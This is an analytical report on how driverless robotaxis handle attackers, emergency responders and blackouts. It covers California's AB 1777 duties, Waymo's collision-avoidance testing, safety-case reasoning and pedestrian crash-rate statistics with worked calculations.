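A driver under attack might creep forward and expect people to get out of the way. In 2018, the Scottish Law Commission and the Law Commission of England and Wales asked whether an automated vehicle should ever "edge through" pedestrians, with some chance of injuring one who didn't move. Of 125 respondents, about 60 were strongly against it and about 30 made arguments in favour, mostly with conditions. The question was about pedestrians in general, not attackers, but many of the arguments apply to both.

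Opponents worried about people who can't see or hear the car coming, or can't move quickly. This is a serious problem for any rule that relies on a crowd moving out of the way, because an attacker may be standing next to a bystander in a wheelchair. John Parkin, a professor who responded to the consultation, argued that vehicles should be subservient to people in cities.

Charles Fox, who later helped run the 2026 experiment, made the strongest case in favour. He argued that a vehicle must pose a small but credible threat of hitting people or otherwise making things unpleasant for them, or they will take priority in every encounter. Such a threat could deter a pedestrian trying to save a few seconds, but is less likely to deter someone already climbing on the hood. The Freight Transport Association would have allowed edging only if the pedestrians were moving, so a car could not have edged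 toward a man standing in front of it to trap its rider. Apollo Vehicle Safety, a consultancy, accepted edging forward to encourage people to give way, but not deliberate contact.

Low speed makes a collision less violent. At 2 mph, or 0.9 metres per second, a car that takes 0.25 seconds to react and brakes at 7 m/s² can stop within about 30 centimetres. But it can still crush someone against a parked car or roll over a person who falls, and the Cruise crash showed that software can badly lose track of someone at ground level. Attackers can also walk alongside a car moving at that speed, so edging forward is useful only if the car soon reaches open road.

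If staying and moving could cause equally serious injuries, moving is better when the rider's risk from staying is greater than the risk to everyone outside from moving. None of the roughly eight reported cases with riders inside involved serious physical injury, but with so few cases the true rate could still be as high as 30%. Several respondents to the consultation suggested sounding a warning before moving, which would reduce the risk to bystanders.

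It is therefore reasonable for a car to edge through a hostile group to save a rider only if someone is breaking in or threatening the rider with a weapon, everyone in front can step aside, and the road beyond them is clear. The car should stop before touching anyone. It should not move if a person is on it, under it or holding on to it, or if the cameras can't account for everyone nearby. This policy might have freed Fulop, but it would have kept Watson's car still while the men were climbing on it. Forcing a way out at that point could be justified only if the rider was likely to be killed or badly hurt, and software shouldn't make that judgment by itself.

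US law gives some support to such an exception. People may generally use deadly force to protect themselves or others from what reasonably appears to be an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and a court may treat driving at someone as deadly force. Two men smashing a windshield in front of a terrified rider might meet that standard, while a man blocking the road and shouting probably would not. The law is much less clear about a company that had planned the manoeuvre, or whose car injured a bystander.

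Koopman told Gazetteer SF that ordinary call-centre staff would probably take too long to understand an attack, and suggested that highly skilled crisis specialists with full control of the car might do better. He said the industry wasn't ready to settle who would be responsible for their decisions. Speed matters in a sudden robbery, but Fulop and Watson were trapped long enough for a specialist to study the cameras. If one ride in 150,000 involved such an attack, Waymo's 500,000 weekly rides would produce only about three cases a week.

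Waymo told the New York Times (in an article reprinted by The Star) that Fulop's experience was a "rare occurrence", but did not announce a change to its rule. Fulop said he would avoid the service at night unless Waymo changed the rule. San Francisco police don't appear to have said when a car may move with an attacker nearby, so Waymo's own cautious rule is the only one known to apply.

### Charging the attackers

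Prosecution can deter attacks without making the car a threat. Some respondents to the consultation wanted a new offence of obstructing an automated vehicle, with the vehicle's recordings as evidence. Others objected that it could restrict people's freedom to cross the road or to walk along country lanes with no pavement. A law limited to deliberate obstruction or threats would avoid most of this problem. Ordinary laws against assault and vandalism already cover the worst attacks.

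Enforcement has been uneven. San Francisco prosecutors used footage from the cars to charge a man with slashing the tyres of 17 Waymos, according to KQED's *Man charged in 17 Waymo tire slashings was caught by robotaxis' cameras*. He pleaded not guilty. In 2025, San Francisco prosecutors charged another man with felony vandalism over four incidents. Denver prosecutors treated the incidents involving cones and eggs as a civil matter and declined to file charges, though they kept collecting evidence.

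San Francisco police classified the attack on Watson's car only as "malicious mischief", which is an offence against property. Watson asked Waymo for the video, but the company refused, saying he had no proper legal justification. Barmann reports that the police can't seek a warrant for it unless Waymo, as the owner of the damaged car, wants to press charges. If so, Watson, who feared for his life, depends on Waymo to start the process that could identify his attackers.

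## Police, firefighters and emergency scenes

Police officers, firefighters and paramedics also get in the way of driverless cars, but they have the authority to direct traffic, and a car that just waits for them to leave can hold up an ambulance. The ADS has to recognise an emergency scene and work out what the responders want it to do. If it can't, they need a way to contact the operator or move the car themselves.

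### Recognising a scene and an order

| Signal | How a car can detect it | Why it is difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Siren | Microphones, even around a corner | Echoes off buildings obscure its direction |
| Flashing lights | Cameras, over several frames | A police car may be passing, stopping a driver or closing the road |
| Flares, smoke and fire | Cameras | Flares are small, and smoke hides what is behind it |
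| Cones and tape | Cameras and lidar | Tape is thin, and pranksters also put out cones |
| Uniforms and hand signals | Cameras that follow a person's arms over time | The officer may be waving at a different driver |
| Spoken commands | Outside microphones | Streets are noisy, and anyone can shout |
| Digital alerts and closed areas | A message to the operator, which passes it to the fleet | Someone has to send it, and a car that is already stuck can't leave |

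The right response depends on the scene. The car should usually pull over for a siren behind it, and stay out of the area if emergency lights are across the road ahead. An officer may direct the car the wrong way down a street, which the ADS would normally refuse to do. The ADS also has little time to respond. An ambulance at 40 mph covers 100 metres in less than six seconds, so it helps a great deal if the microphones pick up the siren before the ambulance comes into view.

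Waymo (2024) says its cars can detect sirens and respond to hand signals. TÜV SÜD, the certification company that later audited Waymo's remote assistance, found Waymo's first responder programme consistent with industry standards. According to an older Waymo guide quoted by the Sun Journal, a car should pull over when a police vehicle flashes its lights behind it, and can then lower its windows so that staff can talk to the officer. But Waymo, Tesla and Zoox don't appear to have published how often their cars miss a siren or misread a gesture.

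The evidence that the cars sometimes fail is better. In its July letter to developers, NHTSA (2026) reported multiple cases in which driverless cars drove straight into active emergency scenes or failed to recognise flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or cones. The agency named no companies and gave no totals, so a failure rate can't be calculated from the letter.

Elliot Slade's ride through the freeway construction zone in May involved several of these signals at once. He told the New York Times, in the article reprinted by The Star, that highway patrol officers sounded their sirens and shouted "Stop, Waymo!" as the car wove past workers, but it kept going. A car that obeyed every shouted order would be easy to hijack, so it makes sense for officers to give spoken orders to a human through the car's voice link, although that takes time and the car has to stop first.

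### From the first officer to a moving car

San Francisco's firefighters start with hand signals when a driverless car is in their way, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed with the CPUC on behalf of the city's emergency services. If the car doesn't respond, they talk to the company through the speaker and microphone on the car's exterior. If the company's staff can't move the car remotely, they can release it for a firefighter to drive away.

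Waymo also has a toll-free hotline for first responders and a QR code on the car's windows that puts them in touch with staff. Smart Cities Dive reports that staff can confirm that the car won't move and explain how to disengage the ADS, disconnect the power or drive manually. Firefighters need that confirmation before they reach under a car or cut into it. Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025) covers how to keep its Jaguars from rolling away, how to disconnect their batteries and where not to cut.

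Guides like this support a law-enforcement interaction plan, in which an operator explains how officials should deal with its cars. In California, the plan must cover emergencies and traffic stops, including how to get the car off the road, according to *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington. Officers depend more on remote staff and tow crews when the car has no steering wheel, as with a Zoox or a Cybercab.

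On March 1, 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance in Austin when it stopped across a street near a mass shooting on West Sixth Street. The car was on its way to pick up a rider. Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* describes a bystander's video of what followed. The car inched forward as a police cruiser pulled up behind it. An officer got out and talked to the company through the car's speaker system. At least a minute later, the car drove off into a parking garage.

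Christa Stedman, a captain with Austin-Travis County Emergency Medical Services, said the car briefly interfered with one ambulance without significantly affecting patient care. Her account is credible because her agency was willing to criticise Waymo publicly over sleeping riders the following month. Nobody appears to have published the ambulance's total delay.

The officer in Austin was right behind the car, knew the procedure and reached someone quickly. San Francisco's dispatchers had fared much worse ten weeks earlier.

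### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote staff and wait for it before proceeding. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level and responses slowed. Waymo (2026) told the CPUC that it suspended service at about 5:55 p.m.

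Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymos drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, about two per car. Several accounts, including The Star's, mistakenly give roughly the number of stops as the number of stuck cars. Some stops had ordinary causes such as heavy traffic, and over 96% ended when the car drove on by itself.

People had to fetch the remaining cars. In KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), a Waymo spokesperson said its roadside crews and tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and first responders moved two. The county transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), puts the total at at least 63. City records list at least four incidents in which first responders moved cars, twice as many as Waymo knew about.

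The records also show three emergencies in which Waymos hindered crews. At the burning substation, the first firefighters to arrive had to move a Waymo so that other units could get in. In the second case, dispatchers sent an ambulance toward Natoma and 7th streets at 5:14 p.m., and a disabled Waymo stopped it on the way. City staff called Waymo's hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55 to ask when its field team would arrive. The ambulance reached its destination 40 minutes late. The patient's condition is not public, so it isn't clear how much harm the delay did.

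In the third, firefighters set out at 5:32 p.m. for a fire near Grant Avenue. The city sent driverless-car companies an "avoid the area" message at the same time and another at 5:37, but a Waymo still blocked one of the fire units. A dispatcher called the hotline at 5:43 and was still on hold at 5:53. The city hasn't published when the car moved.

Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, most of it on hold. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. They were already busy, because the city received about 40% more 911 calls than on an average day. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo himself.

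Even if each of the 31 calls had required ten minutes of work, they would have occupied only about one person on average over the five hours. Officers in the street may have been using the same line, but a few staff reserved for 911 dispatchers could probably have answered these calls promptly. Waymo had already had a warning on June 8, 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline and got no effective help until the mayor texted the company.

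Waymo described the power cut as a novel challenge. Missy Cummings disagreed in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), pointing out that "California loses power all the time." Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo lawyer at a January hearing declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets. The company released its totals three weeks later but still keeps the location and duration of each stop confidential, so the city can't check which stops blocked fire stations or bus routes.

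### When hundreds of cars ask at once

A simple queue shows how quickly the waits for remote assistance can grow in a blackout.

Suppose N cars are driving in the blackout, and each drives for T minutes before it needs an answer. There are c agents available, and each answer takes s minutes. The agents can then give at most c/s answers a minute. If W is the time a car stands still for each request, including the answer itself, each car makes one request every T + W minutes. When all the agents are busy, requests and answers balance:

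N / (T + W) = c / s

which gives

W = Ns/c − T

The table assumes that each answer takes one minute. The number of agents and the driving times are invented, but 800 cars is close to the number in the San Francisco blackout.

| Cars | Agents | Driving time between requests | Time stopped per request | Cars stopped at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 40 | 10 min | Just over 1 min | About 40 |
| 800 | 40 | 10 min | 10 min | 400 |
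| 1,600 | 40 | 10 min | 30 min | 1,200 |
| 800 | 80 | 10 min | Just over 1 min | About 70 |
| 800 | 40 | 20 min | Just over 1 min | About 40 |

With 400 cars, the agents can barely keep up. With 800, half the cars are standing still at any moment, and doubling the fleet again triples the wait. Reality could be worse, because stopped cars cause gridlock, which leads to more requests and more hotline calls. In the last two rows, halving the number of requests removes the queue as well as doubling the staff does.

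Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out so that its cars need fewer confirmations there, and its staff get an internal alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. The company also says it has improved staffing for major incidents, but at a March hearing before the city's supervisors, its representatives wouldn't say how many people it had added.

Waymo's figures suggest that a shortage of agents wasn't the whole problem. The 7,000 crossings over the 11 hours from noon average about 11 a minute, so 11 agents could have kept up even if every crossing had required a one-minute answer. The requests must therefore have been heavily bunched, or cars must have sent repeated requests, or answers must have taken much longer than a minute. Waymo reports a concentrated spike in requests but hasn't published how many there were or how long agents took to answer them.

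Some supervisors were more worried that many agents work in the Philippines. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told them this made no difference during the blackout. He is probably right, since an extra tenth of a second of transmission delay hardly matters when a car is waiting for minutes.

### What California now requires

A California law known as AB 1777 has set deadlines for this kind of help since July 1, 2026. It applies to vehicles with no human operator on board. The text published by FindLaw contains five main duties:

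- The company must run a free hotline for emergency officials whenever its cars are on public roads, and a human must answer within 30 seconds.
- Each car must have a two-way voice link through which an official nearby can reach a human within 30 seconds.
- The person who answers must be able to immobilise the car, move it as the official directs, or let the official move it.
- Officials can send an "emergency geofencing message" that identifies an area. Within two minutes, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid it.
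- If someone on the spot can drive the car manually, the company must give police and firefighters access to the controls and train them.

Heavy trucks are exempt from the voice-link and manual-control duties.

These deadlines cover answering officials and instructing the fleet, but the law sets no limit on how long a car may then take to move. The company could meet the two-minute deadline while a car stayed where it was, boxed in by traffic or waiting for a remote agent. The law doesn't require manual controls either, so a city with many Zoox vehicles would still depend on the company's remote staff.

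California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can't renew a permit or approve a larger operating area unless the company certifies that it complies. The DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* also allows the agency to reduce a company's fleet, operating area or hours, or require a human on board. The agency can impose these restrictions immediately if a hazard is imminent.

Police officers can now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. The company has 72 hours to send the notice to the DMV, or 24 if the officer marks the behaviour as dangerous. The notice carries no fine. According to Land Line, a trucking magazine, critics complain that AB 1777 doesn't specify what happens after a notice is issued, or if a company fails to report one. The DMV's rules partly address this by letting the department restrict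 or suspend the permit of a company that breaks them. In ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*, Koopman said that a fine of several hundred dollars wouldn't mean much to a big company anyway, and that keeping score might be enough to motivate it.

### July 4th and the months since

The fireworks in San Francisco came three days after the law took effect. The Star reports that Waymo prepared by sending an employee to the city's Emergency Operations Center, agreeing to restrict where riders could order cars, and having a team ready to take manual control of stuck vehicles. Yet the centre received reports of stalled Waymos more than two hours before the show began.

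A 30-second hotline could have done little about this, since the city already had a Waymo employee in the room and tow trucks couldn't reach the cars whose batteries had died. Waymo needed to act earlier in the evening, when it could still have withdrawn its cars, starting with those low on charge.

Lurie wrote to California's transportation secretary that the cars had blocked key streets and brought traffic "to a standstill". Barmann reports that Lurie wants Waymo to "prove it before you deploy it". Uber, which competes with Waymo in San Francisco, also blamed Waymo. Waymo accepted that its cars contributed to congestion in the Presidio, a park near the waterfront, but said the trouble had several causes. It also pointed to big events it had served successfully, such as the Super Bowl. More than 100,000 people had come to watch the fireworks, so traffic would have been bad even without Waymos.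 Neither side appears to have published a measured delay to an ambulance or fire engine that night.

There is little public evidence about the new deadlines. Neither the DMV nor Waymo appears to have released hotline answering times, responses to geofencing messages or a count of police notices since July. About two weeks after the law took effect, Lurie asked for state standards for major events and emergencies, which suggests he didn't think the law was enough.

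### Federal pressure and rules elsewhere

NHTSA's letter of July 8 described the cars' inability to deal with emergency scenes as a "functional insufficiency". In safety engineering, the term means that a system can cause harm because its design or abilities fall short, even though nothing has broken. The agency told developers to fix the problem immediately and called them to meetings by the end of the month. By August, it had met with several of them. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) interprets the letter as aimed at Waymo.

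The letter includes no performance test or deadline for a fix, but NHTSA threatened to use its enforcement powers against developers that don't address significant safety concerns. NHTSA says in *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* that it has also begun work on performance standards for driverless vehicles and on its first major guidance for their developers since 2017. Lurie has backed a federal bill that would require a hotline nationwide and set a minimum standard for how emergency medical workers can move a robotaxi.

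Texas and Arizona require companies to give the authorities a plan for how first responders should interact with their cars. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators' *Safe Testing and Deployment of Vehicles Equipped with ADS Guidelines* covers these plans, responses to emergency vehicles and manual traffic control, but states don't have to follow it. Germany's 2021 law requires a human supervisor who can deactivate the vehicle remotely and approve manoeuvres. California's fixed time limits are easier to enforce than a general duty to cooperate, because anyone with a record of the calls can check whether a company met them.

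### Default roadside assistance

At the March hearing, Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, and other city leaders complained that first responders were becoming "default roadside assistance". Patrick Rabbitt, a deputy fire chief, said his crews can't always reach Waymo by phone, and that even when they do, its remote staff sometimes can't move the car.

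Waymo's own crews and tow trucks did nearly all the retrievals in the blackout, so the complaint seems exaggerated if judged by the number of cars. But that count omits the time dispatchers spend on hold and officers spend getting cars to move, and a single car in the wrong place can delay an ambulance by 40 minutes. The city also says its records undercount such incidents because its staff had more urgent work than documenting them.

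Waymo had trained more than 25,000 first responders by December 2025, and it now reports over 35,000 trained in person at more than 150 agencies. At the hearing it apologised for the blackout and described more training for its hotline staff and a system for deciding which problems to handle first. It also agreed with the city that companies rely too much on first responders to remove disabled cars. But it wouldn't commit to connecting the city's "avoid the area" messages directly to its software, even though the message about Grant Avenue had failed to keep the street clear.

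Training helps when a car is blocking a fire engine and nobody from the company can get there in time. It doesn't reduce the number of cars that block responders, and a firefighter who knows how to move a Waymo may have to move more of them. Operators and cities could measure progress better by recording the time from a responder's first attempt to contact the car or the company until the road is clear. In Austin, that time seems to have been a few minutes at most. In San Francisco, the ambulance crew's colleagues were still asking Waymo for a field team 27 minutes after their first call.

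## How these responses are tested

The San Francisco power cut tested Waymo's cars, remote staff and hotline at once, while real ambulances waited. Operators can test many such situations beforehand in computer simulations, on closed tracks or with actors. Most published results cover the last seconds before a collision, and much less is public about tests of what happens after contact, inside the cabin or during 911 calls.

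### Simulations, tracks and drills

The cheapest method is for the operator to replay sensor recordings from real trips through new software and check what the car would now do. The recorded people behave realistically, but they can't react to anything the new software does differently. If the simulated car brakes earlier than the real one did, the recorded driver behind may drive straight through it. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes a partial remedy, used to simulate the seconds after a test driver took over. When the simulated car slows for a pedestrian near a crosswalk, a model of human behaviour replaces the recorded driver behind, and brakes or swerves after a realistic delay. This works for a few seconds of driving, but a man attacking the windows for six minutes is much harder to model, and few recordings include such an attack.

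Invented scenarios fill some of these gaps. Engineers can place a simulated child behind a truck and vary her speed thousands of times without risk to anyone, but they can test only situations that someone has thought of. Koopman notes that Cruise staff used terms such as "unrealistic" and "insane hypothetical" about tracking the pedestrian through the October 2023 crash. A team that sees a situation that way is unlikely to write a test for it.

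On a closed track, engineers can test a car's real sensors, brakes and tyres, and can let the car hit a soft dummy. This is probably the best way to check whether a car detects contact or drives off with someone trapped underneath. But each run takes time to set up, and a dummy doesn't crawl, shout or grab a door handle.

In supervised road driving, an employee sits behind the wheel while the car encounters real strangers. The employee usually takes over before anyone gets hurt, but then testers can't see what the car would have done next. Testers also learn little about how the car responds to people inside it, because the employee would notice an intruder or wake a sleeping rider.

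Drills test people and procedures, for example by having a firefighter try to move a stalled car or a remote agent handle a staged collision. They can expose a wrong phone number or a door that nobody knows how to open. Participants usually know a drill is coming, so they may respond faster than they normally would. Waymo has trained more than 35,000 first responders, but this training isn't a test unless someone measures how well they do afterwards.

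Monitoring after release covers every kind of encounter, including ones nobody anticipated, but riders and passers-by bear the risk. This monitoring also depends on someone noticing the problem. Waymo seems to have learned of the man in the trunk only because the next customer found him.

### Waymo's collision-avoidance tests

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) is the most detailed account of such a test programme. It dates from when Waymo was starting driverless rides in San Francisco and central Phoenix, and describes how the company simulated emergencies caused by another road user, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road or a driver running a red light. All six authors worked for Waymo.

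The engineers first listed combinations of road users, movements and road layouts that could lead to a conflict. They compared it with human crash records and Waymo's own driving data. Moving from the Phoenix suburb of Chandler to San Francisco exposed gaps. Scenes with more than 20 pedestrians in ten seconds were 50 times as likely in San Francisco, so the engineers staged people breaking out of a crowd into the car's path. They also added a scenario in which a pedestrian jumps from the back of a double-parked truck. They favoured scenarios of medium difficulty, because one that every driver passes or every driver fails can't distinguish good drivers from bad. They didn't weight the scenarios by how often they occur, so the results can't be used to predict a crash rate.

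Waymo compared its car with an imaginary driver called NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". This driver is sober and always looking at the danger, which no real driver manages all the time. Its response time follows a straight line fitted to human data:

t = a + br

Here r is the time the surprising event takes to unfold, while a and b come from the data. With invented values of a = 0.4 seconds and b = 0.5, the model responds in 0.5 seconds to a child who runs out within 0.2 seconds, and in 1.4 seconds to a car that drifts across a lane over two seconds. Waymo can make the benchmark stricter by lowering a, and it uses a lower value of a for pedestrians and cyclists than for vehicles.

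After this delay, the model brakes with steadily increasing force up to a maximum, according to the survey *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023). It can also swerve. Waymo simulated braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, then kept the best result. A human has to choose without knowing the outcome, so in this respect the model is better than any real driver. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, the model prevented 84% of the serious-injury risk when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

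To pass, the car had to have no more collisions and no more serious-injury events than the model in each of 35 groups of scenarios, and in the totals for vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. An impact with a child counted as a serious-injury event if the predicted chance of serious injury was at least 1.5%. For other pedestrians the threshold was 10%. The car could therefore pass despite hitting simulated pedestrians. If the model hit 40 in a group, the car could also hit 40, including some that the model avoided.

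Waymo ran more than 13,000 scenarios, 48% of them involving pedestrians or cyclists, and reported that the car met the standard. It didn't publish the number of collisions in each group. Before each launch, it repeated about 70 scenarios on a track with soft dummies to check that the simulation produced at least as many collisions as the track did.

A comparison with supervised driving showed that the list was incomplete. Of 419 simulated collisions based on moments when a test driver had taken over, 106 (25%) matched no existing scenario, and Waymo added them. The list probably misses a larger share of the emergencies that are too rare for test drivers to have met.

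A release can also pass the benchmark with more simulated collisions than its predecessor, as one did with crossing pedestrians. The engineers found that the new software braked early and hard where the old software had passed close by, and braking may well be the more cautious choice. Given that finding, and because the release still met the standard, they did no further testing.

The exclusions matter most for unexpected people. The collision count leaves out impacts on a stationary car, such as the e-scooter rider who ran into a stopped Zoox. Neither measure covers the car's behaviour after an impact, so a car that stays still after hitting someone gets the same score as one that drives off with them underneath. The tests also begin with a surprise, so they show little about whether the car should already have slowed down. Koopman raised this objection in the Santa Monica case.

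These results predate Waymo's expansion to freeways, more cities and newer vehicles, and the company doesn't appear to have published newer ones. In September 2026, Waymo directed readers to a paper that describes its criteria for judging readiness but doesn't give test results. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) offers a single model of how human drivers avoid collisions, with public code. Waymo doesn't appear to have announced whether it will use such a model as its benchmark.

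### One claim in a safety case

A safety case is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The best-known standard for driverless vehicles is UL 4600, which the US standards organisation UL first published in 2020. Koopman led the drafting. Under UL 4600, a company divides a broad claim, such as "this car is acceptably safe", into narrower ones until each rests on evidence that someone can check. The company must also have an independent assessment and take measurements after release to detect whether any claim has stopped being true. UL 4600 sets no maximum crash rate and prescribes no particular test, so two companies can follow it with very different evidence.

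Take the claim that the vehicle will not move while a person is under it. It depends on sensors, software, brakes and people.

| What has to be true | Evidence needed | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects contact with a person | Track tests with dummies of several sizes, at low speeds and against every side | A child crawls under a parked car without bumping it |
| The software remembers someone its sensors have lost | Simulations and track runs in which a person disappears close to the car | The software places the person beside the car instead of under it |
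| No other function can set the car moving | A review of every function that can start the car, and tests with wrong maps, restarts and lost connections | The car pulls over or makes way for an ambulance |
| Remote staff release the car only after accounting for everyone | Unannounced trials with recorded scenes, including people partly out of view | An agent sees a clear road ahead and releases the car |
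| The brakes hold | Tests on slopes and without power | Another vehicle pushes the car |

The Cruise crash would have disproved the claim at the second and third rows. Koopman points out that Exponent nevertheless found no hardware or software failure. The design was inadequate, so checking each part against its specification would probably have found nothing wrong. Koopman also argues that such a system has to withstand mapping errors, because every map will contain some. The tests therefore need to include deliberately wrong maps.

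The last row shows that the claim is too broad, because no operator can guarantee that another vehicle won't push its car. A more defensible claim is that after contact with a person, the car will not move under its own power until a trained agent has accounted for everyone nearby. Covering the case of the child who crawled under a parked car then requires a separate claim, and probably a sensor or a check before departure.

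The company also has to decide how much failure is acceptable. If the software misses 1% of trapped people and staff wrongly release the car in 2% of the other cases, the car would move in about 3% of cases. If a person became trapped once every 10 million miles, the pessimistic end of Cruise's estimate of how often a similar collision would happen, a fleet driving 200 million miles a year would have 20 such cases a year and drag someone about once every 20 months. A good safety case would include that rate and justify accepting it.

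Waymo says it judges readiness through its safety case. It has described its general approach but doesn't appear to have published the full case, so outsiders can't check whether it covers a trapped person.

### Crash rates for pedestrians

Crash records can show whether predictions from pre-release tests were right. The newest comparison for pedestrians comes from Waymo and covers Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. *Rise of the machines* (2026), an independent study by IIHS researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, uses older data from the first four of these areas.

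| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Through June 2026 | 2021 to 2024 |
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | About 50 million |
| Crashes counted | Any reported injury | Serious enough that a reasonable person might tell the police |
| Waymo's pedestrian crashes | 7 | 1 |
| Expected from human drivers | 93 | About 4 |
| Difference | 93% fewer | 76% fewer |
| 95% confidence interval | 84% to 97% fewer | 97% fewer to 69% more |

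Waymo gives no confidence interval for pedestrians, so the one in the table comes from a standard Poisson calculation, in which a count of seven is compatible with a true average of 2.8 to 14.4. This calculation treats the human benchmark as exact, so the real uncertainty is somewhat greater.

Waymo's benchmark uses police crash records and mileage from the areas where it operates, excluding freeways. The company gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure because drivers fail to report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that adjustment, the number of pedestrian injury crashes expected of human drivers falls from 93 to about 63, and Waymo's cars still have 89% fewer.

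A common objection to both comparisons is that the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues accept this average as a useful baseline but warn that beating it doesn't make a fleet "safe". In an earlier version of its data page, Waymo replies that it wants to measure how its cars change current road safety, and that mileage for attentive, sober drivers is hard to obtain. That is a good reason for choosing this benchmark, but the benchmark doesn't show how the cars compare with careful drivers.

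Empty cars also distort some comparisons. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, analysed federal crash reports from several operators and found that a smaller share of crashes involved an injury for driverless cars than for human drivers. About 42% of that gap disappeared when Jang counted only driverless cars with someone aboard. This matters less for pedestrians, who can be hurt whether or not anyone is in the car.

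The operators also write the crash descriptions. Jang used a language model to classify them and found that its classifications tended to follow the operator's framing. Recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other party in 26 crashes, but the model classified only seven of them that way. Teoh and colleagues used human readers, but they worked from the same kind of descriptions. They judged that only six of 39 pedestrian incidents across all companies might have warranted a police report, a number small enough that a few different judgments could change the result.

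A Waymo spokesperson told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the IIHS study confirmed the company's earlier analyses. The study supports them for crashes overall, which were 68% less frequent than for human drivers, but it included only one pedestrian crash, too few to confirm much about pedestrians. In its September post, Waymo called its data "unequivocal" and said that at least 841 people had avoided injury. Waymo was more careful in its methodology section, where it accepted that no perfect comparison with human drivers exists.

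Still, there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure far fewer pedestrians per mile than average drivers do in these five areas. This finding can't be extended to Tesla, Zoox or the Chinese operators. Teoh and colleagues could calculate rates only for Waymo because the other companies in their data published little or no mileage.

### Why a good average can hide a rare failure

Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, argued that people should judge this technology on millions of miles of data, not a single viral video, Smart Cities Dive reports. He is right about overall safety, since one crash can't establish a rate, but one crash can reveal a design fault that doesn't show up in the average. Cruise had to recall 950 vehicles because one collision revealed a faulty rule.

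Such a fault would barely change Waymo's pedestrian figure. If a car dragged one of the seven pedestrians after hitting them, the count would still be seven, because each crash counts once. If a rare fault injured five more pedestrians, the figure would still be 87% below the benchmark. The figure doesn't include the man who died in Dallas, because the crash happened in August and Dallas isn't one of the five areas.

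### How many rides without an incident are enough

To learn about a rare failure from ordinary service, an operator needs a very large number of rides. If each ride has the same independent chance p of a particular failure, the chance of completing n rides without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The table applies this rule to a service with 400,000 rides a week, as Waymo had in February 2026.

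| Rate to rule out | Rides needed with no failure | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | About 5 days |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 7.5 weeks |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | About 17 months |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | About 14 years |

At the August level of 500,000 rides a week, the 7.5 weeks drop to six. A single failure raises the upper bound to about 4.7/n, so the operator needs about 4.7 million rides to show a rate below one in a million. If the operator notices only half of all failures, three million rides with no recorded failures rule out only rates above two in a million.

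Strictly, a software change restarts the count, because the earlier rides tested different software. An operator that updates its cars every month could never complete the 7.5 weeks. It can reasonably carry over some of the old record if it shows that the change doesn't affect the behaviour being tested, but this is hard to show. Waymo's school-bus fault came from a change to its prediction software, and NHTSA is still examining the repair. The operator should at least repeat its simulations and track tests before it relies on the old rides.

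Staged tests can produce evidence sooner than road driving because they create the rare situation on purpose. The risk of a dragging is the rate of encounters multiplied by the chance of failure per encounter. If 3,000 varied trials with a trapped dummy produce no failures, the 95% upper bound is one failure per 1,000 encounters. At a rate of one trapped person per 10 million miles, that would mean at most one dragging per 10 billion miles. To show the same on the road, an operator driving 3.9 million miles a week would need about 150 years without a dragging. But the staged result holds only if the trials resemble real crashes. For example, 3,000 runs with the dummy directly in front of the bumper would not have reproduced the raised leg that misled Cruise's software.

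### Testing the remote staff

The same arithmetic applies to remote agents. Suppose an operator wants to show that its agents give fewer than one wrong answer in 1,000 to a certain kind of question, such as whether a school bus has its signals on. It needs 3,000 correct answers in a row. At 30 seconds each, that is 25 hours of work, or about 20 minutes for each of 70 agents. The test scenes should appear unannounced during live work, and the unusual answer should often be the correct one.

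To test separately whether the ADS catches mistakes, engineers could deliberately give the simulated car wrong advice and count how often it follows it. A published count would be much better evidence than the companies' assurances to Senator Markey that their systems ignore dangerous advice, especially after the school bus incident in Austin.

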